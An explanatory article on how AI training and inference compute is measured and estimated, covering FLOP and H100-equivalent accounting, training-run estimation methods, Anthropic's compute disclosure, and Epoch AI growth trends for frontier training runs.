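# Training compute growth, the rising share of inference, and how many AI chips will be needed

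## What AI chips are used for and how their use is measured

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors specialised for training and running artificial intelligence models. The best known are Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium series and Nvidia's GPUs, which descend from graphics chips. Companies use them to develop models, which includes training and the trial and error around it, and to run finished models for people and businesses that want answers or code. Running a trained model is called inference.

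The computation used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. The world had about 20 million AI accelerators by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A growing share of them runs finished models for users and for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps.

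The number of AI chips the world will need depends on how fast training runs and use of the models grow, and use could grow faster. Epoch AI observed in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for model output appeared to be outgrowing the capacity to supply it, though direct comparisons are difficult. Forecasts of how many chips will be needed are easy to misread because "compute" can mean work done or machines available, and people often state it in units of electricity or money.

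### What an accelerator does

A trained language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for combining them with input text. Training sets the parameters. The model processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words, and generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip multiplies a list of numbers representing that token by a grid of parameters, feeds the result into the next grid, and so on through the model until it has a score for each possible next token.

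These multiplications consist of a huge number of small products and sums, most of which do not depend on one another. An ordinary processor, or CPU, does comparatively few of them at a time, while an accelerator does hundreds of thousands in one clock cycle. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of how much AI computing power will exist, starts from the fact that accelerators far outperform CPUs at both training and inference because most of the computation in each can run in parallel.

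The amount of arithmetic a job takes depends mainly on the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it processes. Doubling either roughly doubles the work. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only the parameters in use count.

### Work done and capacity available

The work AI chips do is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The definition in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also includes assignments, which store a value. According to Higham (2023), a flop once meant a multiplication together with the addition that follows it, and the present meaning became standard only after a textbook adopted it in 1989. Many chips now perform that pair in one step, but the industry counts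 it as two operations, so anyone who counts it as one will get half the industry's figure.

FLOP measure the amount of work done, much as kilometres measure the length of a journey. The speed at which a chip can work is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Writers often confuse the two by using the abbreviation "FLOPs", which means the amount to some and the rate to others, and the post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends dropping it altogether.

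Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has a top speed of about 989 trillion FLOP/s, which Lockwood derives from the chip's parts in *peak FLOPS*. The chip has 528 units for matrix arithmetic. Each performs 512 paired multiplications and additions, or 1,024 operations, per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second. Running at top speed all day, the chip would do about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Real chips fall well short because they spend part of their time waiting for data, for other chips or for the next job. A fleet's FLOP/s therefore limits how much work it can do, and a forecaster has to estimate separately how close the fleet comes to that limit.

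The figure of 989 trillion applies to 16-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers makes them less precise but roughly doubles a chip's speed. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 reaches 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, the figure in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should count every operation equally, whatever its precision. A training run in 8-bit arithmetic can therefore have the same total in FLOP as one in 16-bit arithmetic but need only about half the chip time.

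Analysts add up different makes of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. These are "dense" rates. Nvidia also quotes rates twice as high for calculations in which half the values are zero and the chip can skip them, but those rates aren't comparable with dense ones.

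Epoch AI calls H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on chips' on-paper specifications. The essay *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that the FLOP is becoming an inconsistent unit, because new chip designs differ in what counts as one operation. For chips now in wide use, memory is the more pressing problem. When a model writes text, the chip must fetch parameters from memory again for each new token, and its arithmetic units may sit idle in the meantime. Two chips with equal FLOP/s can therefore serve users at quite different speeds, so H100e is a weak guide to how many users a stock of chips can serve, though it remains a sensible unit for the stock itself. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI chips* page includes a newer measure, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

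Electric power is the other common measure of capacity, mostly because companies disclose it more readily than chip counts. A figure in gigawatts should specify which power it measures. Epoch AI (2026) defines IT power as the electrical capacity that a site's computing hardware needs. According to Epoch AI, the whole facility needs 20 to 50 percent more for cooling and other overheads, and its average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity. The chips' own rated power is only about half of the facility's total.

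The amount of computing a gigawatt supports also depends on the chips. Epoch AI allots about 1,450 watts of IT power to each H100 and 2,090 watts to each GB200, a later Nvidia chip that counts as 2.53 H100e. At those rates, a gigawatt of IT power supports about 690,000 H100e with H100s and about 1.2 million with GB200s. A developer that triples its power capacity while moving to newer chips therefore more than triples its computing capacity.

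### From experiment to finished model

Before training a model for release, researchers try out ideas on small models, then on larger ones, and discard most of the ideas. They use existing models to write synthetic data, which is artificial text for a new model to learn from. They also train some models that their company never releases. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* separates all of this work from the final training run, which produces the released model.

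The final run has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, predicting each token from the ones before it. The training software compares each prediction with the actual next token, works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts the parameters slightly. The prediction step is called a forward pass, and the correction step is called a backward pass. Inference needs only forward passes, so processing a token takes less computation in inference than in training.

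In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the developer gives the model tasks whose results a program or another model can score, such as mathematics problems or coding problems with tests. The model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at each task, and the software then adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use this method to make reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Generating a rollout is the same computation as answering a user, so reinforcement learning combines inference with parameter updates. It tends to get less arithmetic out of each chip than pretraining does.

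After that the developer deploys the model, and users start sending it requests.

Compute is classified as development or inference according to its purpose. Experiments, synthetic data generation, rollouts and final training runs all serve to make models, so they count as development compute, even when the chips run only forward passes. The inference share counts only running models for users and customers. A developer's own researchers now also use its models heavily to write code and run experiments. This borderline case is growing in importance, and it counts as development because the work serves to make models.

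Training compute is the total FLOP of the runs that produce one released model, so it is narrower than development compute. The AI Act attaches duties to models above certain thresholds of training compute, and the European Commission's guidelines on what counts towards them draw the boundary slightly differently. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants the compute used to generate all 100 included. Developers may leave out failed experiments, evaluations that only diagnose the model, and the training of separate models that score attempts. The resulting figure will be higher than the compute of the final run alone if the developer generated a lot of synthetic data, but it will still exclude most research compute.

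### Why the same chips can usually do both jobs

Training and inference use largely the same multiplications, and the large developers run both on the same kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) treats research, training and serving products as uses of a single fleet. Microsoft said on an earnings call that it was building a "fungible fleet" for everything from pretraining to inference. A company can move chips from research to serving customers when a new product attracts many users, and back when demand falls. The split between development and inference is therefore largely a management decision, and it can change much faster than the number of chips.

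Developers cannot always move chips between inference and training. A large training run connects many thousands of chips over a fast network, because every adjustment of the parameters uses results from all of them. Inference consists of separate jobs that each fit on a few chips or a few racks. Capacity scattered over many small sites may therefore serve users well but be of little use for a large training run. Older chips drop out of frontier training but remain in wide use for other work. Contracts can also limit reassignment. Epoch AI points out that when a cloud company runs a developer's model for its own customers, the developer may have no power to reassign those chips to research.

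### Three fractions that share a name

Statements about "the share of inference" can refer to a fraction of one developer's compute, of all AI compute, or of money spent.

A developer's inference share is the fraction of its total computing capacity that serves its users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides OpenAI's compute in this way. The fraction depends on which chips are counted as the developer's. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to run its models for their customers, whereas OpenAI historically did not pay for the equivalent chips at Microsoft. The same kind of customer request could therefore count toward Anthropic's compute but not OpenAI's.

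One laboratory's accounts can't show how AI compute is split worldwide, because the world's AI compute has far more varied uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that much of it falls outside the leading laboratories' budgets. This compute runs recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and whatever cloud companies' customers want.

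A use's share of spending can also differ from its share of operations, because some chips cost more per hour than others and chips that are paid for are not always busy. Research chips lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments, so a dollar of research may buy fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final training run. Inference also uses chips less fully than training does, so it is hard to say in general whether a use's share of spending overstates or understates its share of operations.

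The inference share can vary widely depending on how it is measured, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100e and uses half of them to serve customers, so its inference share is 50 percent. If the rest of the world has 900,000 H100e and uses 700,000 of them to run models for users, inference's share of all AI compute is 75 percent. If the developer serves customers on older chips at $1.50 per H100e-hour and does its research on newer ones at $2.50, inference takes 37.5 percent of its chip budget. All three figures are correct, but a forecaster who applied the developer's 50 percent to the whole stock would underestimate inference by 250,000 H100e.

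### The chain of estimates

A forecast of future accelerator needs rests on a series of estimates, most of which feed into later ones.

1. The compute of one training run, in FLOP. Developers seldom publish it, so outsiders work it out from the model's size and data or from the chips and the time.
2. The trend across many such runs, which gives the size of future ones.
3. The stock of chips, in H100e, and who uses it.
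4. The split of that stock between development and inference. This also links a single run to the much larger body of research around it.
5. The demand for tokens from users and agents, now and in later years.
6. The number of tokens that one accelerator can serve per second. Dividing the tokens demanded per second by this rate gives the accelerators that inference needs.
7. The projection, which adds the accelerators for development to those for inference and compares the sum with what chipmakers can supply.

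Errors in token demand and tokens per accelerator multiply, so if each is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the estimated number of inference chips could be four times too high or too low. The number of existing chips provides a partial check. If an estimate of the chips needed today far exceeds the number that exist, either the estimate is wrong or some demand is going unmet.

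## Estimating the compute of a single training run

When a developer has not published a model's training compute, outsiders can estimate it in two ways. They can calculate the number of operations training required from the size of the model and the amount of text, or they can calculate how many operations the chips could have done during the run and allow for the time the chips were idle. *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, describes both methods, and Epoch AI still uses them to fill gaps in its database of AI models. The totals in that database cover pretraining and all later training of the same model, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes them.

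### Counting operations

For a language model, the usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. In the forward pass, each takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass takes about twice as much work because the software has to calculate both how the error depends on each layer's parameters, to adjust them, and how it depends on the layer's inputs, to continue to the previous layer. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP and the total is 6 FLOP per active parameter per token. Sevilla and colleagues found that the backward-to-forward ratio is often close to two to one in other kinds of neural network as well.

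Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Repeated text counts each time the model processes it. The formula leaves out some of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The omitted amount is usually small when the training passages are a few thousand tokens long, but it grows with their length.

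Many large models are sparse, meaning a small routing component sends each token through only a few of the model's blocks of parameters. The compute depends on the parameters active for each token, while the memory needed depends on all of them, as the guide *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) explains. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, putting the trillion into the formula gives a compute estimate 20 times too high.

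The method works best for open-weight models, because their parameter counts are public and their developers often report the number of training tokens. For closed models, outsiders usually have to guess both numbers.

### Counting hardware

The other formula starts from the chips:

training compute ≈ chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent utilization, the run uses about 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

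Estimators nearly always have to assume some of these inputs. OpenAI wrote that training its 2020 image model ImageGPT took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, but didn't give the number format or the utilization. Epoch AI assumed 30 percent utilization and 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that utilization in large training runs is typically 30 to 50 percent. In a study of two Chinese developers, it assumed only 15 to 35 percent for pretraining because the H800, a relative of the H100, has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips. Together, these ranges span 15 to 50 percent, so an outsider who knows exactly how many chips were used and for how long could still get the compute wrong by a factor of three.

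Developers also report utilization in different ways. Model FLOP utilization counts only the arithmetic the model requires. Hardware FLOP utilization also counts the recalculation of intermediate results that the software discarded to save memory. An estimate that uses the hardware figure is therefore higher than the operation count for the same run.

The peak speed must match the number format too, because confusing 8-bit with 16-bit arithmetic doubles or halves the result. Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 32-bit operations alike, so the published totals do not correct for this error.

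Both formulas are worth using when enough information is available. The 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in the earlier example would take 10,000 H100s about 35 days at 40 percent utilization. If the developer had reported using 10,000 chips for six months, the model would probably be larger than people thought, or the chips would have spent much of that time on other work.

### What reinforcement learning adds

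Generating a rollout, one of the model's attempts at a task, takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Training the model on that rollout takes a forward and a backward pass, which adds about 6. The total is therefore about 8 FLOP per active parameter per generated token if the developer trains on every rollout, and about 5 if it discards half of them. If another model scores the attempts, its forward passes add to this total.

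For the model with 100 billion active parameters, a trillion rollout tokens would add 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 7 percent of its pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning would use as much compute as pretraining at 15 trillion rollout tokens. Developers rarely say how many rollout tokens they generate, so most of the evidence on reinforcement learning compute is scattered remarks about its relative size.

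Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in everything after it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Then developers found ways to improve reasoning models by using much more compute in the later stages. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1 percent of pretraining compute to match it in eight months. Epoch AI expected that the rate could not last much longer than a year.

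A few developers have been more specific. Elon Musk's xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, its 2025 model, as for Grok 3 (Palazzolo, *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*). Cursor, which makes software for programmers, disclosed that reinforcement learning for its model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the base model (Digital Applied, *Post-Training Is the Moat*, 2026). Digital Applied concludes that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at the frontier laboratories generally, but one coding model can't establish that. The comparison depends heavily on the size of the base model, because a small one takes relatively little compute to pretrain. For the largest general-purpose models, it seems safe to say only that the old figure of 1 percent is out of date.

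Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less reliable, because chips do less arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they read it, and it is unclear how much less. Epoch AI gives the utilization for reinforcement learning as 5 to 20 percent in the main text of its study of Chinese developers, but uses 1 to 10 percent in the appendix.

The share of a training run that went to reinforcement learning depends on whether it is measured in chip time or FLOP. Suppose a developer divides its chip time equally between pretraining at 40 percent utilization and reinforcement learning at 10 percent. Reinforcement learning then takes half of the chip time but only a fifth of the FLOP. Chip time is the better measure for estimating how many accelerators the developer needs, but databases and laws use FLOP.

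### How far off the estimates can be

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* rates its training compute estimates as "Confident" (accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction), "Likely" (within a factor of 10) or "Speculative" (within a factor of 30). A speculative estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is compatible with anything from 10^25 to 9 × 10^27 FLOP. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no estimate, and Our World in Data observed in December 2026 that many of these are the newest leading models.

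Filling such gaps by assuming that a newer or better model took more compute often leads to errors. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 still probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, once all the experiments are included.

Developers often make several models from one pretrained base, which also makes the compute of a single run hard to estimate. Recent disclosures of pretraining loss suggest how common this may be. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosures, reports a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for o3, on OpenAI's scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet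 all have a loss of about 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale. A shared base is the more natural explanation for each group, though separate pretraining runs could end at the same loss by coincidence.

If three models share a base that took 10^26 FLOP to train, and each adds 10^25 FLOP of its own, each has a training compute of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding the three totals gives 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, although the developer performed only 1.3 × 10^26. A forecaster estimating how many chips the developer used should therefore count the base once, as Epoch AI does in its work on research spending.

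Synthetic data raises a similar question. Epoch AI asks whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its training text. There is no settled answer, and including that compute could make a small model's total many times larger.

### Anthropic's correction

Outsiders had an unusual chance to check their estimates in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in response to a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reported. Public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's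 founders, made the same point on social media that day and added that many of the models took much less.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The gap between the disclosure and the higher outside estimates therefore can't be explained by the limit leaving out reinforcement learning.

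Anthropic knows how much compute its own training runs used, so its statement deserves more weight than any outside estimate of them. A developer might want to report less than 10^26 FLOP, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use that threshold to decide which models count as frontier models. But 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25, which would bring more of its models within reach of such laws. The statement gives a ceiling only for "most" of the models, without naming them, so the largest ones may exceed it.

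Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, thinks they did. In his reply to backslashN, he wrote that the statement is compatible with more than 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably for Opus 5.5. But he revised his estimate for the Opus 4 series, which he had put at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the revision shows how such errors build up.

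Nesov had inferred the size of these models partly from what Anthropic charges for their output and partly from assumptions about its profit margin and how fully it uses its chips. He arrived at 650 billion active parameters and assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens. The formula then gives 6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He now suggests 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. The parameter count fell by less than a third, but because he ties the number of tokens to the number of parameters, that change alone cuts the total by about half. Halving the tokens per parameter cuts it by half again.

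He also changed his assumption about the number format from 8-bit to 16-bit. Since 16-bit arithmetic runs at half the speed, his hardware estimate fell only by half, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to about 25,000. The new figures are still guesses, but they show that a large error in estimated FLOP can produce a smaller error in the estimated number of chips.

The correction applies directly only to Claude, but people also use prices and performance to estimate the training compute of other closed models, and there is no obvious reason why this method should work better for those. Estimates made this way should now have wider margins of error, especially on the low side.

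At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, because training methods are improving so fast. Even with smaller runs, Anthropic might still need as many chips. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

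### Grok 4 and the largest known runs

Outside estimates for xAI and OpenAI are several times higher than Anthropic's ceiling. Epoch AI put Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and for a time listed it as the largest known training run. It based this estimate on xAI's disclosures about the hardware for Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much xAI scaled up training for Grok 4. Epoch AI also estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost about $490 million, but warned that both the FLOP and the chip time are very uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague.

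Epoch AI calculated the cost in two ways, once from rental prices and once from the price of the hardware and electricity, and got $490 million each time. Both calculations use the same figure of 246 million hours, so an error in that figure would make both costs wrong, and comparing them would not reveal it.

The hours and the FLOP figure offer a rough check on each other. At full 16-bit speed, H100s would do about 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 246 million chip-hours. To reach 5 × 10^26, they would have had to average 57 percent of that speed, which is above Epoch AI's typical range of 30 to 50 percent. At 40 percent, the total would be 3.5 × 10^26. If half the hours went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization and the rest stayed at 40 percent, it would be about 2.2 × 10^26. Some use of 8-bit arithmetic could explain the 5 × 10^26 figure, so the check does not rule it out, but a forecaster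 could reasonably use a range of 2 to 5 × 10^26. Even the bottom of that range is about twice the ceiling that Kaplan gave for most Claude models.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, has overtaken Grok 4 and now has the highest estimate in Epoch AI's database, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, Our World in Data reported in December. That is nearly twice Grok 4's estimate and more than nine times Anthropic's ceiling. Training GPT-6 Astra would take 100,000 H100s about 275 days at 40 percent utilization, so OpenAI presumably used a larger cluster or newer chips.

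The seven models with the highest estimates all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Anthropic's absence fits Kaplan's statement, but the ranking also depends on which developers release enough information for an estimate. On present evidence, the largest known run used about 10^27 FLOP, and a model can be at the frontier with less than a tenth of that.

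## Measuring how fast training compute grows

"Frontier" can mean the AI models that perform best or the ones trained with the most compute. Trends in training compute track the second group. GPT-6 Astra belongs in such a trend because its training run was so large, but many of the 2026 Claude models may not, even though some of them advanced the state of the art.

### Fitting a line to the data

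To measure growth, analysts plot each model's training compute against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where each step up means ten times as much compute. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and regression finds the line that best fits the points. If the line rises by 0.7 steps a year, compute grows about fivefold (10^0.7) each year and doubles every 5.2 months.

The measured growth rate depends heavily on which models are included. Epoch AI calls a model notable if it comes from a paper with more than 1,000 citations, sets a record on a well-known benchmark, has historical importance or runs in a widely used product. Many notable models are small, so their trend describes the field as a whole. To track the frontier, Epoch AI includes only models that ranked among the largest by training compute when they were released. Its 2024 study used the top ten, and its current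 dashboard uses the top five. A model that qualified at release stays in the sample even after many larger ones have appeared.

Another option is to keep only the models that used more training compute than every earlier model. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* plots these records from Epoch AI's database as a line that rises only when a new model sets one. The line is easy to read, but it rests on few models, and an estimate that is too high stands as the record until a larger run passes it.

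To estimate the uncertainty in a growth rate, Epoch AI refits the line hundreds of times, each time to a random sample of the same models in which some appear more than once and others not at all. The middle 90 percent of the resulting slopes gives the 90 percent interval. This interval accounts for chance in which models are in the dataset, but not for errors shared by many of the compute estimates. If outsiders have overestimated the training compute of most of the recent closed models, the whole interval will be too high.

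### From 4× to 5× a year

In 2022, Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about 4× a year since 2010, meaning that it was four times as large each year as the year before. Its 2024 study, *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year*, had three times as many compute estimates and gave nearly the same rate. Epoch AI also fitted lines to other groups of models and other periods:

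| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2× | 2.7–3.8× |
| Notable | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8× |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Top ten at release | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9× | 5.9–8.0× |
| Top ten at release, without AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9× |
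| Top ten at release, with AlphaGo | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3× | 2.8–4.1× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |

Training compute for language models as a group grew 9.5× a year because the early ones were far smaller than the largest AI systems of the day and developers were catching up. The largest language models caught up around mid-2020, about when OpenAI released GPT-3, and their training compute has since grown about 5× a year. Applying the 9.5× rate to them for four years would have given an estimate 13 times too high.

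A few unusual models can also change the estimated growth rate. Two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, used far more compute than other systems of their time, mostly to simulate games. Including them raises the starting level for the period after 2018, which lowers the growth estimate for that period from 4.2× to 3.3×.

Training compute for the largest models grew more slowly after about 2018 than before, whether or not AlphaGo is included. Epoch AI suggests, though not confidently, that early experiments were small compared with the hardware researchers could already get, so researchers could scale up quickly until about 10^22 FLOP, beyond which they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips.

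Epoch AI checked the overall rate by projecting forward from GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Growth of 4× a year gives 10^25 FLOP for the largest model in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and 4 × 10^25 in December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Growth of 5× a year gives 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25, fall between these projections.

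In 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* put growth among the top five language models since 2020 at 4.8× a year. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard gives 5×, and a summary of its findings gives a 90 percent interval of 4× to 6×. The rise from 4× in the 2022 study to 5× now is weak evidence that growth has sped up, because the earlier figure covers notable models since 2010 and the later one only the largest language models since 2020. For notable models since 2010, Epoch AI's figure was still 4.4× in September 2025.

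The difference between the two ends of the interval compounds. Over four years, growth of 4× a year multiplies compute by 256, and growth of 6× a year multiplies it by about 1,300.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

A developer can increase the compute of a training run by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for top-ten models released since 2018, with 80 percent intervals:

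- The number of chips grew 1.69× a year (1.50–1.91×).
- The length of the run grew 1.53× a year (1.37–1.71×).
- The speed of each chip grew 1.41× a year (1.36–1.48×).

These rates multiply to about 3.6× a year, less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period. The figures differ because Epoch AI has chip counts for some models and run lengths for others. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3× a year.

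On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Among the top five models, more chips account for closer to half. Developers may also have used slightly more of their chips' capacity each year, but Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models and left this factor out.

For a forecast of accelerator needs, these rates matter more than the total. After four years of growth at these rates, the largest run would use almost 180 times as much compute but only about 8 times as many chips. Because the chips would also be faster, the run would need about 32 times as much capacity in H100e. If runs could keep getting longer, a forecaster who assumed that capacity must grow as fast as FLOP would overestimate the need more than fivefold.

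### What the growth costs

Training costs grow more slowly than training compute because a dollar buys more computation each year. The Epoch AI dashboard lists cost growth of 3.5× a year without giving a method or an uncertainty interval, but the figure is consistent with the dashboard's other numbers. AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 percent a year since 2023, and dividing the 5× annual growth in training compute by 1.49 gives cost growth of about 3.4× a year.

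Earlier estimates were lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the amortized cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with a 95 percent interval of 2.0× to 3.1×. Amortized cost covers only the part of the chips' working life that a run uses up. A developer has to pay for the whole cluster at the start, and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that this upfront cost grew about 3× a year for the largest runs.

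Small differences in these rates lead to large differences in cost within a few years. If Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million in 2025 was typical of the largest runs, growth of 2.4× a year would bring the cost of such a run to about $7 billion in 2028, and growth of 3.5× would bring it to $21 billion.

The cost of the most expensive known training runs has recently grown more slowly than either rate. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost in Epoch AI's database, adjusted for inflation. It rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026, or about 2× a year. At 3.5× a year, it would have risen about 65-fold. Some of the gap may come from expensive runs that aren't counted because they have no cost estimate, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on 3.5× as a description of the last three years.

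### How long a run can last

Training runs for the largest language models have become about 1.4× longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's data on the run lengths of 38 such models. This is slightly below the 1.53× per year it found for top-ten models since 2018.

Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate, because a long run ties a developer to old technology. Suppose a company wants to release a model on a certain date. It can start early and train for longer, or start later with better chips and better algorithms. If the two together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L delivers useful compute in proportion to:

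L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time spent training, and the second is the loss from starting with technology that is L years older. Their product is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumed that each year algorithms become 3× as efficient and chips deliver 1.35× as much compute per dollar. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, so the best run length is about 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects the trend in run length to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

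The formula assumes that a training run keeps the chips and methods it started with. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through with some engineering effort, which weakens the argument for stopping at nine months. In its separate 2025 analysis, Epoch AI took one year as the maximum length and found that compute growth would reach that limit around March 2029. Competition could keep runs shorter than either limit, because a company's rivals would release several models during a year-long run.

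Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute can grow only as fast as hardware capacity. To estimate that rate, Epoch AI calculated how much compute each frontier model's hardware could have delivered in exactly one year. This amount grew 3.2× a year, compared with 4.8× for actual training compute. Only 19 models had the necessary data, and the 90 percent interval for the 3.2× estimate is 2.3× to 4.3×. The trends in chip numbers and chip speed since 2018 give a lower rate of about 2.4× a year.

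Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or spreading a run over several sites, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. They could also give the largest run a bigger share of their chips. Their fleets are growing quickly, with compute spending up about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But the largest run can grow faster than the fleet only until it uses most of the developer's chips, leaving few for research and customers.

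### Whether the trend still holds

Epoch AI's projection from GPT-3 worked well up to the end of 2023. Extended to September 2026, it gives about 1.9 × 10^27 FLOP at 4× growth a year and 7.6 × 10^27 at 5×. The highest estimate for any model by then was 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra, which is about half the lower projection and an eighth of the higher one.

This doesn't refute the dashboard's figure of 5× a year, because GPT-3 was the largest model of its time and a line that starts there is flatter than one through the top five models. But comparing one record holder with another avoids this problem, and growth from Gemini Ultra to GPT-6 Astra was still only about 2.9× a year. GPT-6 Astra's actual training compute would have to be about 2.5 times the estimate for the true rate to be 4×, and more than four times the estimate for it to be 5×. Errors that large are possible for closed models,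 so the slowdown is likely but not certain.

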